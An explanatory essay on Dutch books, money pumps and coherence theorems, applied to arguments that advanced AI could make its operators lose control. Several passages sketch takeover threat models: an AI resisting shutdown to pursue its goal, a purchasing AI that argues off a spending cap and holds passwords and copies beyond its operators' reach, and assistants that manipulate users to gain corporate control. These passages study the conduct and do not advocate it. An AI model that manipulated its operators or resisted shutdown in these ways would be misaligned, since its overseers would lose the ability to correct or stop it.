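# Dutch Books, Exploitation and Whether a Smarter-than-Human AI Could Outmanoeuvre Its Operators

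## What it means to exploit or outmanoeuvre someone

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An old result in the field is that an agent whose wants or beliefs contradict one another can make a series of choices that each look good at the time but together guarantee a loss. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have built two arguments on this result. The first is about what a very capable AI system would be like if nobody could take advantage of it in this way. The second is about what such a system could do to the people who run it, since people's own wants and beliefs often contradict one another.

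The usual illustration is a series of taxi rides. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website of explainers about AI, describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a ride to a city she prefers. Starting in Berkeley, she pays $50 to reach San Francisco, $50 more to reach San Jose and another $50 to return to Berkeley. She is back where she began with $150 less, although no driver lied to her or overcharged her, and she may make the same trip again. The example is a variant of a loop through Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007).

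The AI researcher Katja Grace points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that someone who flies to Paris and back has also paid to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted to see Paris. The taxi passenger loses only because we assume that she cares about her money and where she ends up, and that the rides themselves are worth nothing to her. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, likewise defines an agent as exploited when it uses up resources and gets nothing in return that the agent itself values.

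### Agents, credences and utilities

An agent is anything that picks its actions because they are likely to achieve some goal. A person, a company or a chess program can be an agent, whatever its goal and however it works inside. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. Its credence in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. Doubling every utility changes no choice, so a utility only means something in comparison with other utilities.

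Expected utility combines these numbers by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an act by the agent's credence that it will follow, then adding up the results. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes an agent that values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Suppose a stranger offers to take the agent's apple and toss a coin, giving the agent an orange on heads and a plum on tails. If the agent thinks the coin is fair, the expected utility of the trade is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 it gets from keeping the apple, so it should trade. If it suspects the coin is weighted and has a credence of only 0.3 in heads, the expected utility is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it should keep the apple. Trading is the better choice whenever its credence in heads is above one third. An agent that trades on a fair coin may still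 get the plum, but that is bad luck, whereas the taxi passenger loses however things turn out.

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, whether or not it calculates any utilities. Arbital gives the example of a hospital administrator who funds every option that saves more than one life per $500,000 and refuses every option that saves fewer. He acts as if he had put a price of $500,000 on a life, even if the thought of such a number would horrify him. Similarly, calling an AI system an expected utility maximiser is a claim about its choices, and it could be true of a system with no utilities written down anywhere in it.

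Coherence is the technical word for the consistency that the taxi passenger lacks. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, which require, for example, that an agent's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Preferences are coherent when they obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms, transitivity, rules out loops like hers. An agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

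### Three kinds of exploitation

People use the word "exploit" for at least three different things, and the two arguments about AI draw on all of them.

Sure-loss exploitation means taking advantage of an agent's incoherence so that it loses whatever happens. A Dutch book exploits incoherent credences with a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together must lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its denial. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1. A money pump exploits incoherent preferences with a sequence of trades, like the taxi rides. In Grace's more everyday example, an assistant program buys its user a gym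 membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership provided, which is a loss by the assistant's own standards if it values both a good membership and the user's money.

The exploiter in these cases does not have to be smarter than the victim. A bookmaker who sells a Dutch book needs to know the prices at which the agent will bet, but needs no opinion about who will win the race. There need not even be an exploiter. Omohundro recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. This used up the bird's time and energy, though nobody gained from it.

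Strategic exploitation means gaining at an agent's expense, or steering its choices, through better information, foresight or commitment. The victim may be perfectly coherent. Suppose a woman is buying a used car and has a credence of 0.9 that the gearbox is sound, even after allowing for the owner's wish to be rid of it. A sound car is worth $8,000 to her and a faulty one $3,000, so the car's expected value to her is 0.9 × $8,000 + 0.1 × $3,000 = $7,500, and she pays $7,000. But the gearbox is failing, as the seller knows, so she loses $4,000 even though nothing was wrong with her credences or preferences. This was not a Dutch book, because she would have gained $1,000 if the gearbox had been sound. *Summary*, Riley Harris's digest of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, gives the similar case of an investor who loses out to someone who knows the stock market better.

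Foresight and commitment can give someone an edge in much the same way. A company that offers a free trial may foresee that many customers will forget to cancel. A supplier who has publicly sworn never to give discounts leaves the customer to pay the list price or go without. The edge in these cases need not be higher general intelligence. The car's owner, for example, had driven it for longer. Still, an agent that reasons better than others will tend to have an edge more often and on more subjects.

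Displacement happens when one agent ends up with resources that another needed. Suppose a factory draws so much water from a river that a farmer downstream can no longer irrigate. The factory's managers have not bet against the farmer, traded with him or misled him, and they may not know he exists. They could be much less clever than he is, because displacing someone only requires an advantage such as being upstream, richer, earlier or stronger. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, takes up the worry, which it traces to Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI systems with harmless goals might do serious harm of this sort as a side effect of amassing resources.

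### Operators and loss of control

Operators are the people or institution that run an AI system and are responsible for correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Loss of control means that the operators can no longer correct, stop or replace the system and cannot regain that ability.

The definition above is narrower than some in the literature because it requires the loss of control to persist, though it leaves the severity open. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether the loss must be permanent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but does not say that the loss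 is permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity and persistence into deviations that are easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control that people can still contain at great cost, and a "strict" loss of control that is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

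Other papers define loss of control differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts it as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This could happen even if they can still unplug it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. The paper also stresses that whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant. A company might be unable to stop its own system while the government could still cut the power to the building.

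An AI system's operators can lose money, an argument, or the power to correct the system, and these losses are easy to confuse. Imagine a wholesaler that lets an AI system do its purchasing. In the first year the system agrees to bad terms with a supplier, and the firm loses $200,000. The managers can still read the accounts and switch the system off. In the second year they propose to cap its spending, but the system makes a persuasive case against the cap and they give way. They have lost an argument, perhaps wrongly, but they can still reopen the question. Some years later they want to do so, and find that the staff who knew how to buy stock have left, that only the system holds the passwords and contracts, and that it runs from copies they cannot reach. If they cannot reverse this, they have lost the power to correct the system. The earlier losses bear on loss of control only insofar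 as they helped cause this situation, for instance by leaving the system's spending uncapped.

Uuk and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, distinguish two ways operators could lose control of an AI system. The loss is passive when people hand over decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust until oversight becomes impractical, and active when the system itself works against oversight.

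### The two arguments

In what follows, "advanced AI" means AI systems at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Argument A starts from the AI's own consistency:

A1. An agent with incoherent credences or preferences is open to sure-loss exploitation.

A2. Advanced AI will not be open to sure-loss exploitation.

A3. So advanced AI will be coherent, and will act as an expected utility maximiser.

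A4. For most goals that it might have, acting in this way will favour taking resources that people hold.

A5. Advanced AI will be able to take those resources, whether or not its operators object.

Conclusion A: Operators will lose control of advanced AI.

Omohundro covers most of this argument in his ten-minute talk, and Arbital gives a more guarded version of the step from A1 to A3. A4 relies on money, energy and continued operation being instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Omohundro observes that any activity uses up space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and that an agent with more of these can do better at almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to win chess games therefore has a reason to acquire more hardware. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot win games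 while it is off. The argument does not involve sure-loss exploitation after A3, and the harm to people in its conclusion is displacement.

Argument B starts from the operators' weaknesses:

B1. Operators have inconsistent preferences or credences, or they are less well informed than the AI system they run.

B2. A more capable AI system can find these weaknesses and use them.

B3. The gains from doing so will add up to power that the operators cannot recover.

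Conclusion B: Operators will lose control of the system.

The "or" in B1 means that the argument covers both sure-loss and strategic exploitation, so it could apply even to operators who never contradict themselves. Omohundro already gives part of the reasoning when he remarks that adversaries have an incentive to seek out an agent's irrationalities and take its money. He had in mind a pressure that makes every agent, including AI systems, more rational over time. But he also expected the economists' picture of a rational agent to fit AI systems much better than people. If so, the AI would be the adversary, and its operators would still have irrationalities for it to find.

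As for B3, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) sketches how small gains might accumulate. In its scenario, AI personal assistants manipulate their users' emotions and feed them slanted information. The users hand over more and more important tasks, including the design of more advanced AI, until the assistants effectively control large corporations.

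## Dutch books: sure losses from inconsistent probabilities

Argument A begins with the premise that an agent with incoherent credences or preferences can be exploited for a sure loss. For credences, the premise rests on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti about agents that bet at prices matching their credences.

### From credences to prices

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow, and a bet pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0, or 80 cents. Paying 70 cents for the bet looks like a bargain to her, paying 90 cents looks like a mistake, and at 80 cents she should be indifferent. De Finetti identified a person's credence with this break-even price, an idea the textbook chapter *Probabilism* calls "the betting interpretation".

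She should also be willing to take the other side at the same price, accepting 80 cents now and paying out $1 if it rains. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls this the fair-price assumption, under which an agent with credence q in a claim will pay up to q for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, and will sell the same bet for q or more. The bookmaker in a Dutch book is whoever chooses which bets to buy from the agent, which to sell to it, and how large to make them.

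### De Finetti's theorem

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea first, remarking in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). De Finetti published his theorem in 1937, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. Together these results show that a finite set of credences admits a Dutch book if and only if it breaks the probability axioms.

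The encyclopedia gives a recipe for a Dutch book against anyone who breaks one of the three probability axioms. The first is that no credence may be less than 0. If a man's credence in a claim were −0.1, he would sell a $1 bet on it for −10 cents, which means he would pay the bookmaker 10 cents to take a bet that could only cost him more. The second is that a claim that must be true has a credence of 1. If he gives only 0.95 to "it will rain or it won't", the bookmaker buys that bet from him for 95 cents and collects $1. The third is that when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences.

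In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a real example of a violation of this last axiom. They asked a language model about a stock's return on the next trading day. It gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall (up to one standard deviation, a measure of how much the stock usually moves) and 0.3833 for a small rise. When asked separately about a small move in either direction, it gave 0.8167, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker can therefore buy the two separate bets, which are too cheap, and sell the combined bet, which is too expensive. The Dutch book puts one third of a unit on each bet. If the unit is $300, each winning bet pays out $100, and the bookmaker's gains and losses are as follows.

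| Bookmaker's bet | Small fall | Small rise | Larger move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "small fall" for $40.00 | +$60.00 | −$40.00 | −$40.00 |
| Buys "small rise" for $38.33 | −$38.33 | +$61.67 | −$38.33 |
| Sells "either" for $81.67 | −$18.33 | −$18.33 | +$81.67 |
| Total | +$3.34 | +$3.34 | +$3.34 |

The bookmaker gains $3.34 whatever the stock does, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar of the $300 staked. Nobody traded on the model's answers, so the profit only measures how inconsistent they are with one another.

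Conversely, if an agent's credences obey the three axioms, no finite collection of bets at its prices can guarantee a loss. Each bet has an expected payoff of exactly zero by those credences, so any finite collection does too, whereas a collection that lost money in every possible outcome would have a negative expected payoff. The restriction to finitely many bets matters because some infinite series of bets would produce a sure loss even for agents who obey the axioms.

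### Measuring the sure loss

A bookmaker who doubles every bet doubles the profit, so a measure of incoherence needs a limit on the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total at 1 and define the arbitrage profit as the best worst case that a bookmaker can secure:

maximum over b of [ minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, and bᵢ is the stake on that claim, which is negative when the bookmaker bets against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. The sum is the bookmaker's net gain in outcome j, as in the bottom row of the table. The bookmaker chooses the stakes that make the smallest gain across all outcomes as large as possible. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many claims.

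The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest difference on any single claim. In the stock example, the three answers are inconsistent by 0.0334. Raising each of the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, and smaller changes to all three would not be enough. The bookmaker's profit per dollar was also 0.0111.

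The guaranteed profit cannot exceed this distance. If the bookmaker had to trade at the nearest coherent prices, then by the converse theorem no bets could guarantee a profit. Trading at the stated prices instead gains the bookmaker at most the stake times the difference in price on each bet. Since the stakes add up to no more than 1, the total gain is at most the largest difference.

Andrews and Sarkar use a game to show that the bookmaker can always guarantee a profit equal to the distance between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. The bookmaker picks bets, an opponent picks coherent probabilities, and the bookmaker receives the expected payoff of the bets under those probabilities. If the bookmaker goes first, the opponent makes the bookmaker's worst outcome certain, so the bookmaker receives only the guaranteed profit. If the opponent goes first, the bookmaker stakes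 everything on the claim where the chosen probabilities differ most from the stated ones. The opponent therefore does best to pick the nearest coherent set, and the payoff is the distance. The minimax theorem implies that the order of play doesn't change the result in a game of this kind, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

The arbitrage profit depends on how one limits the stakes. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 that capping each bet separately gives a different distance, the sum of all the adjustments instead of the largest one. The stock example scores 0.0334 on that measure. Adding a question can also raise the profit but never lower it.

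A score of zero does not show that forecasts are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd but coherent, so no bookmaker could build a Dutch book against them.

### Changes of belief over time

People can also lose for certain by planning to revise their credences in the wrong way. Under the usual rule, conditionalisation, a person who learns a fact should adopt the credences she already had on the supposition of that fact. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose a racegoer has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain before the race and a credence of 0.8 that her horse will win if it rains, but plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in a win once she sees rain. The bookmaker sells her three bets: $1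 if it rains and the horse wins (price 40 cents), 80 cents if it stays dry (price 40 cents), and 20 cents if it rains (price 10 cents). She pays 90 cents in total, and each price is fair by her present credences. If it stays dry, she collects 80 cents and is 10 cents down. If it rains, she collects 20 cents, and the bookmaker pays her 60 cents, which she now thinks fair, for a bet that pays him $1 if the horse wins. That bet cancels her first one, so she has 80 cents back and is again 10 cents down.

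*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a limit on the sure loss. Let D be the largest difference, for any event, between the probability a bettor gives it now and the probability she expects, on average, to give it after updating. If she cannot lose more than she has, the largest share of her wealth that anyone can take for certain is D/(1 + D). For the racegoer, D is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1, provided she would update correctly on a dry day, so the limit is about 9% of her wealth. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the strategy also depends on her having planned in advance to move to 0.6, because otherwise the bookmaker cannot know beforehand which bets would guarantee a profit.

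### What the bookmaker needs to know

In the stock example, the bookmaker needed only the model's three answers and the fact that a small move is either a small fall or a small rise. He needed no opinion about the stock, no data that the model lacked and no more intelligence than it takes to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the crucial difference between a Dutch book and a loss to someone who knows more of the facts, such as the used-car buyer's loss.

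Some philosophers go further and count a Dutch book as evidence of irrationality only if the bookmaker could make it without knowing more than the bettor. An example from William Talbott shows why. A woman who ate spaghetti last night is 99% sure she did. She eats it about one night in ten and knows that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner, so her credence then will be about 0.1. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 bet on the spaghetti for 99 cents now and buy it back for 10 cents next year. She would lose 89 cents for certain, yet her credences seem sensible on both dates. Christopher Hitchcock argues that the bookmaker may have to use information she no longer has. If he forgot the first bet, as she forgot the dinner, he would not know which side to take next year.

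Requiring that the bookmaker know no more than the bettor does not settle every case. David Christensen describes a man who has just taken a drug that within the hour will make him believe he can fly. A bookmaker could buy from him now, for a cent or two, a bet that pays a dollar if he can fly, and sell it back for close to a dollar once the drug has worked. The bookmaker has no advantage in information, since both of them know about the drug, yet it is hard to see what is wrong with the man's present credences. His problem is that he will be in no state to trade later, and he can foresee this.

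Difficult mathematics is a more important exception for the arguments about AI. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and strict versions of the axioms require everyone to have a credence of 1 in it. Someone who has not heard of the proof might reasonably sell, for 90 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the theorem is true. But a bookmaker can't know that buying this bet is safe without knowing that the theorem is true. So where the logical relations are hard to work out, greater intelligence does help the bookmaker, and an incoherent bettor may be safe from opponents with too little computing power to find the mistake.

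### Ways of avoiding the loss

The theorem concerns prices. Getting from there to an actual loss takes several assumptions about the agent, and people often fail to satisfy them.

An agent does not have to buy and sell bets at the same price. In the stock example, suppose the model charged $1.20 more than its fair price for each bet it sold and paid $1.20 less for each bet it bought. The bookmaker would then pay $80.73 for the two separate bets and receive $80.47 for the combined one, so it would no longer have a sure profit. In general, a margin on every $1 bet at least as large as the arbitrage profit is enough to protect an agent completely. Ordinary betting shops already quote such margins for reasons unrelated to coherence.

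A deeper problem, which Brian Hedden raised in 2013, is that the standard way of pricing a bet already assumes that an agent's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. Take the agent from the first Dutch book, with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. If it pays 51 cents for a $1 bet on the claim, it stands to gain 49 cents or lose 51. Weighting each outcome by the agent's credence in it gives 0.51 × 49 − 0.51 × 51, or about −1 cent, so the agent should refuse. It breaks even at 50 cents on this bet and on the opposite one, and at those prices the two bets together cost $1 and return $1. An agent that calculates this way avoids that Dutch book even though its credences are incoherent. Premise A1 therefore needs an assumption about how an agent turns its credences into choices, as well as one about the credences themselves.

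The bookmaker also relies on the agent to judge each bet on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets in the hope of winning enough for a newspaper, but refuse to make both because losing both would leave him without the bus fare. One reply is to make the bets in units of utility instead of dollars, but this also assumes that the utilities of separate bets add up.

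The Dutch book argument works best for moderate stakes, where each dollar matters about as much as the last. Someone who would happily take a small bet may be afraid to take a large one at the same odds, and when the stakes are very small, people have what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The argument therefore applies better to a company that places thousands of modest orders a day than to a person betting next month's rent.

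Someone who notices that the three stock bets add up to a sure loss can turn down the last one. She might also come out ahead, because the same inconsistent prices would guarantee her a gain if the other party took the opposite side of each bet, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. For reasons like these, many philosophers now read the theorem as a test for inconsistency rather than a forecast of losses. This seems close to Ramsey's own view, since he objected that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The language model's answers have this fault even if nobody bets against them, because they value the same prospect at $81.67 as a whole and $78.33 when it is split into two parts.

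An agent with inconsistent probabilities will find losses hard to avoid if it must post prices, accept every bet at those prices, and face an opponent who is trying to make money. An insurer that has to publish its premiums and accept all applicants is close to this position. An AI system would be too if its owners had it quote prices to anyone. If the system could add a margin or turn customers away, its probabilities could stay inconsistent for years without it losing anything to a bookmaker.

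## Money pumps: sure losses from inconsistent preferences

Premise A1 covers preferences as well as credences. An agent with coherent credences can still have inconsistent preferences. The taxi example involves no probabilities, but the passenger's preferences violate one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. For A1 to be true of preferences in general, violating any of the other three axioms would also have to expose an agent to a sure loss.

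### The four axioms

X ≻ Y means that an agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it strictly prefers X or is indifferent between them. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The axioms apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. Every p and q below lies strictly between 0 and 1.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two options, if only as equally good.
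- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. The agent will give up a middling option for a gamble between the best and the worst if the odds are good enough, and will refuse if they are bad enough.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p and Z. Mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides does not change which side the agent prefers.

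A representation theorem shows that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks its options as if by expected utility. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of the 1940s, which uses four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The converse also holds, so any agent that ranks its options by expected utility obeys all four.

We can derive utilities from the earlier fruit example by assigning 1 to the orange, the best outcome, and 0 to the plum, the worst. The apple's utility is then one third, because the agent was indifferent between keeping the apple and taking a gamble with a one-third chance of an orange and otherwise a plum. Completeness and continuity help to guarantee that such a break-even chance exists. Transitivity and independence ensure that utilities found this way also fit the agent's other choices.

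Nothing in the theorem concerns trades, traders or losses. Yet writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that does not maximise expected utility must be open to a sure loss. Arbital describes a large family of them, though by its own account its demonstrations are closer to intuitive arguments that such a theorem should exist. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, examined the results that people usually cite and found none that fits the description. Several are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The Dutch book theorems involve sure losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem, which Arbital suggests is the real argument, rules out strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever happens, but it assumes that preferences are complete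 and transitive.

Deriving the axioms from "no sure losses" therefore requires a separate money pump for each axiom, and each pump relies on its own assumptions. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), is the most careful attempt at this.

### Transitivity

The taxi passenger prefers Berkeley to San Jose, San Jose to San Francisco, and San Francisco to Berkeley. Such a cycle can have an innocent cause. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. To keep her sugar intake down, she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

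The sequence of taxi rides described earlier exploits only a passenger who doesn't look ahead. Suppose a passenger knows from the start which rides the drivers will offer. Once in San Jose, she would pay to return to Berkeley. Leaving San Francisco for San Jose would therefore end with her back in Berkeley with $100 less, and she would rather stay in San Francisco. So she takes the first taxi and refuses the second, having paid $50 to be in a city she prefers to Berkeley. This reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction.

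Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers so that the payment comes first. A driver in Berkeley tells the passenger that he will go away for $50. If she refuses, he will offer her a free ride to San Jose, and if she refuses that too, a free ride to San Francisco. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers San Francisco to Berkeley. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between San Jose and San Francisco, and she would take San Jose. At the first offer, then, she can either stay in Berkeley with $50 less or end up in San Jose with all her money. She is willing to pay $50 to get from San Jose to Berkeley, so she pays him to go away. She could have stayed in Berkeley without paying by refusing all three offers.

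Some critics object to backward induction because it assumes that the agent would keep choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson designed this pump to avoid the objection. At each step, the rational choice given her preferences ends the dealing, so the argument doesn't need to assume that she would choose rationally after a mistake. If small changes in price do not change her preferences, she can lose more than a million dollars over a longer series of offers.

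Transitivity also rules out some preferences that do not form a strict cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste and is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Small prices turn this into a cycle. She prefers one lump for free to two lumps for a cent, and two lumps for a cent to three lumps for two cents. If the extra sweetness is worth more than two cents to her, she also prefers three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. This argument assumes that a cent is enough to break a tie. It also does not cover an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C. Gustafsson has to assume completeness to deal with that case.

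### Sticking to a plan

The passenger could also keep her money by resolving at the outset to refuse all three offers and then doing so, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. If she still prefers San Francisco when the last offer comes, he argues, it would be irrational to refuse it just because she once planned to. If making the plan changes what she wants, she has escaped only by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. And if she finds a way to bind herself to the plan, she is using an option that the original problem did not include and that could be made too expensive to be worth taking.

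She might instead say that she also prefers not to be exploited. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about avoiding exploitation for its own sake. On the original rides, she can no longer stay in Berkeley for free once she is in San Jose and can pay to return, and he sees no reason why that lost option should still count. When the driver asks for payment first, she can foresee that she would not end up in Berkeley for free, so he thinks she should treat that option as already lost.

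Even if he is right about all this, A1 is about who loses money, not who is rational. A machine that always carried out its plans would refuse the three offers and lose nothing, whether or not its last refusal was rational. The pump works only on agents that choose whatever they now prefer among the options still open to them. Many agents may choose this way, but the pump argument has to assume that they do, much as Dutch book arguments have to assume something about how an agent prices bets.

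### Independence

Arbital shows how to pump someone who violates independence, using a simplified version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (gamble 1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 10% chance of $1 million (2A). No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.09 × u($5 million) > 0.1 × u($1 million). Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by ten gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first.

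The pump is possible because the second pair of gambles is a 10% chance of playing the first pair. Suppose a host will roll two ten-sided dice, one after the other, to get a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, the player wins $1 million on 90 to 99, and if it is set to B, she wins $5 million on 91 to 99.

1. The switch starts at A, so the player has gamble 2A. She prefers 2B and pays a cent to move the switch to B.
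2. The host rolls the die for the first digit. Unless it shows a 9, the player wins nothing wherever the switch is.
3. If it does show a 9, position A now guarantees $1 million, while position B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. These are gambles 1A and 1B. She prefers 1A and pays another cent to move the switch back.

Compared with leaving the switch alone, she is two cents worse off if the first die shows a 9 and one cent worse off if it does not.

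A player who looked ahead would see that she was going to undo the change, so she would not pay the first cent. Gustafsson's version for her also puts the payment first. The switch starts at B, and for a cent the host will lock it there. If she declines and the first die shows a 9, she can move the switch to A for free, and she knows that she would. Declining therefore leaves her with gamble 2A. She would rather have 2B, even for a cent, so she pays. But she could have had 2B for free by declining the lock and leaving the switch alone.

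This pump works against anyone whose strict preference between two options reverses when the options become parts of a larger lottery, even if their other preferences are incomplete or intransitive. The full axiom also rules out a change from strict preference to indifference. To cover that case, Gustafsson assumes completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one possible prize better always makes a lottery better.

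A similar argument applies to people who dislike bets with unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone will draw a ball from each. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, suppose that such a person is about to learn whether the two balls match. They prove that, for at least one colour, she will then like the second-urn bet at least as much as the first-urn bet whatever she learns, even though she now prefers the first. She can foresee this change, and they show that it leads her to give up, for no gain, something she could have kept for free. Their proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive.

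### Continuity

Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse to accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. These preferences, another of Gustafsson's examples, violate continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, works out what an agent with such preferences will pay. If it is due to get two candy bars with a 10% risk of death, it will pay a cent to remove the risk. It will pay the same cent if the risk is 1%, 0.1%, one in a trillion, or smaller still, as long as it is above zero.

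This is not a sure loss, because in the rare case where the agent would have died, it is much better off for having paid. Bales calls the agent "quasi-exploitable". Gustafsson regards the argument as almost a money pump, but cites a result by Kowalczyk (2020) showing that a real one is impossible. An agent could first minimise the chance of the worst outcome, use the chance of the second-worst to break ties, and so on up the list. Such an agent violates continuity but obeys the other three axioms, and nobody can pump it for a sure loss.

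A1 is therefore false as a claim about all four axioms, but this seems to weaken Argument A only slightly. Bales points out that there are formal models of agents whose preferences don't satisfy continuity. In a typical model, the agent maximises one utility and uses a second only to break ties. An AI system that put one goal infinitely far above all others would not strictly be an expected utility maximiser, but it would still closely resemble the single-minded agent that Argument A describes.

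### Completeness

Completeness is more important and more disputed. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the album's owner prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two pots holding equal amounts of money, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But she might still have no preference if someone added a dollar to the egg. She then has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Forcing her to choose does not close the gap, since she can pick arbitrarily.

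The simplest pump against her comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The woman starts with the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and since she does not prefer the egg, she may well accept. He then offers to return the egg if she gives him the album and $1. She does not prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so she may accept this too. If she does, she has the egg again but is a dollar poorer.

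Her preferences allow both trades but require neither. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. It is a poor scheme for the trader because she may want to keep the album after the first trade.

Thornley replies that she can protect herself by never choosing anything that is worse, by her own preferences, than an option she has already turned down. When she took the album, she turned down the egg. The egg less a dollar is worse than the egg, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing does not leave her worse off by her own preferences, because she did not prefer the egg less a dollar to the album.

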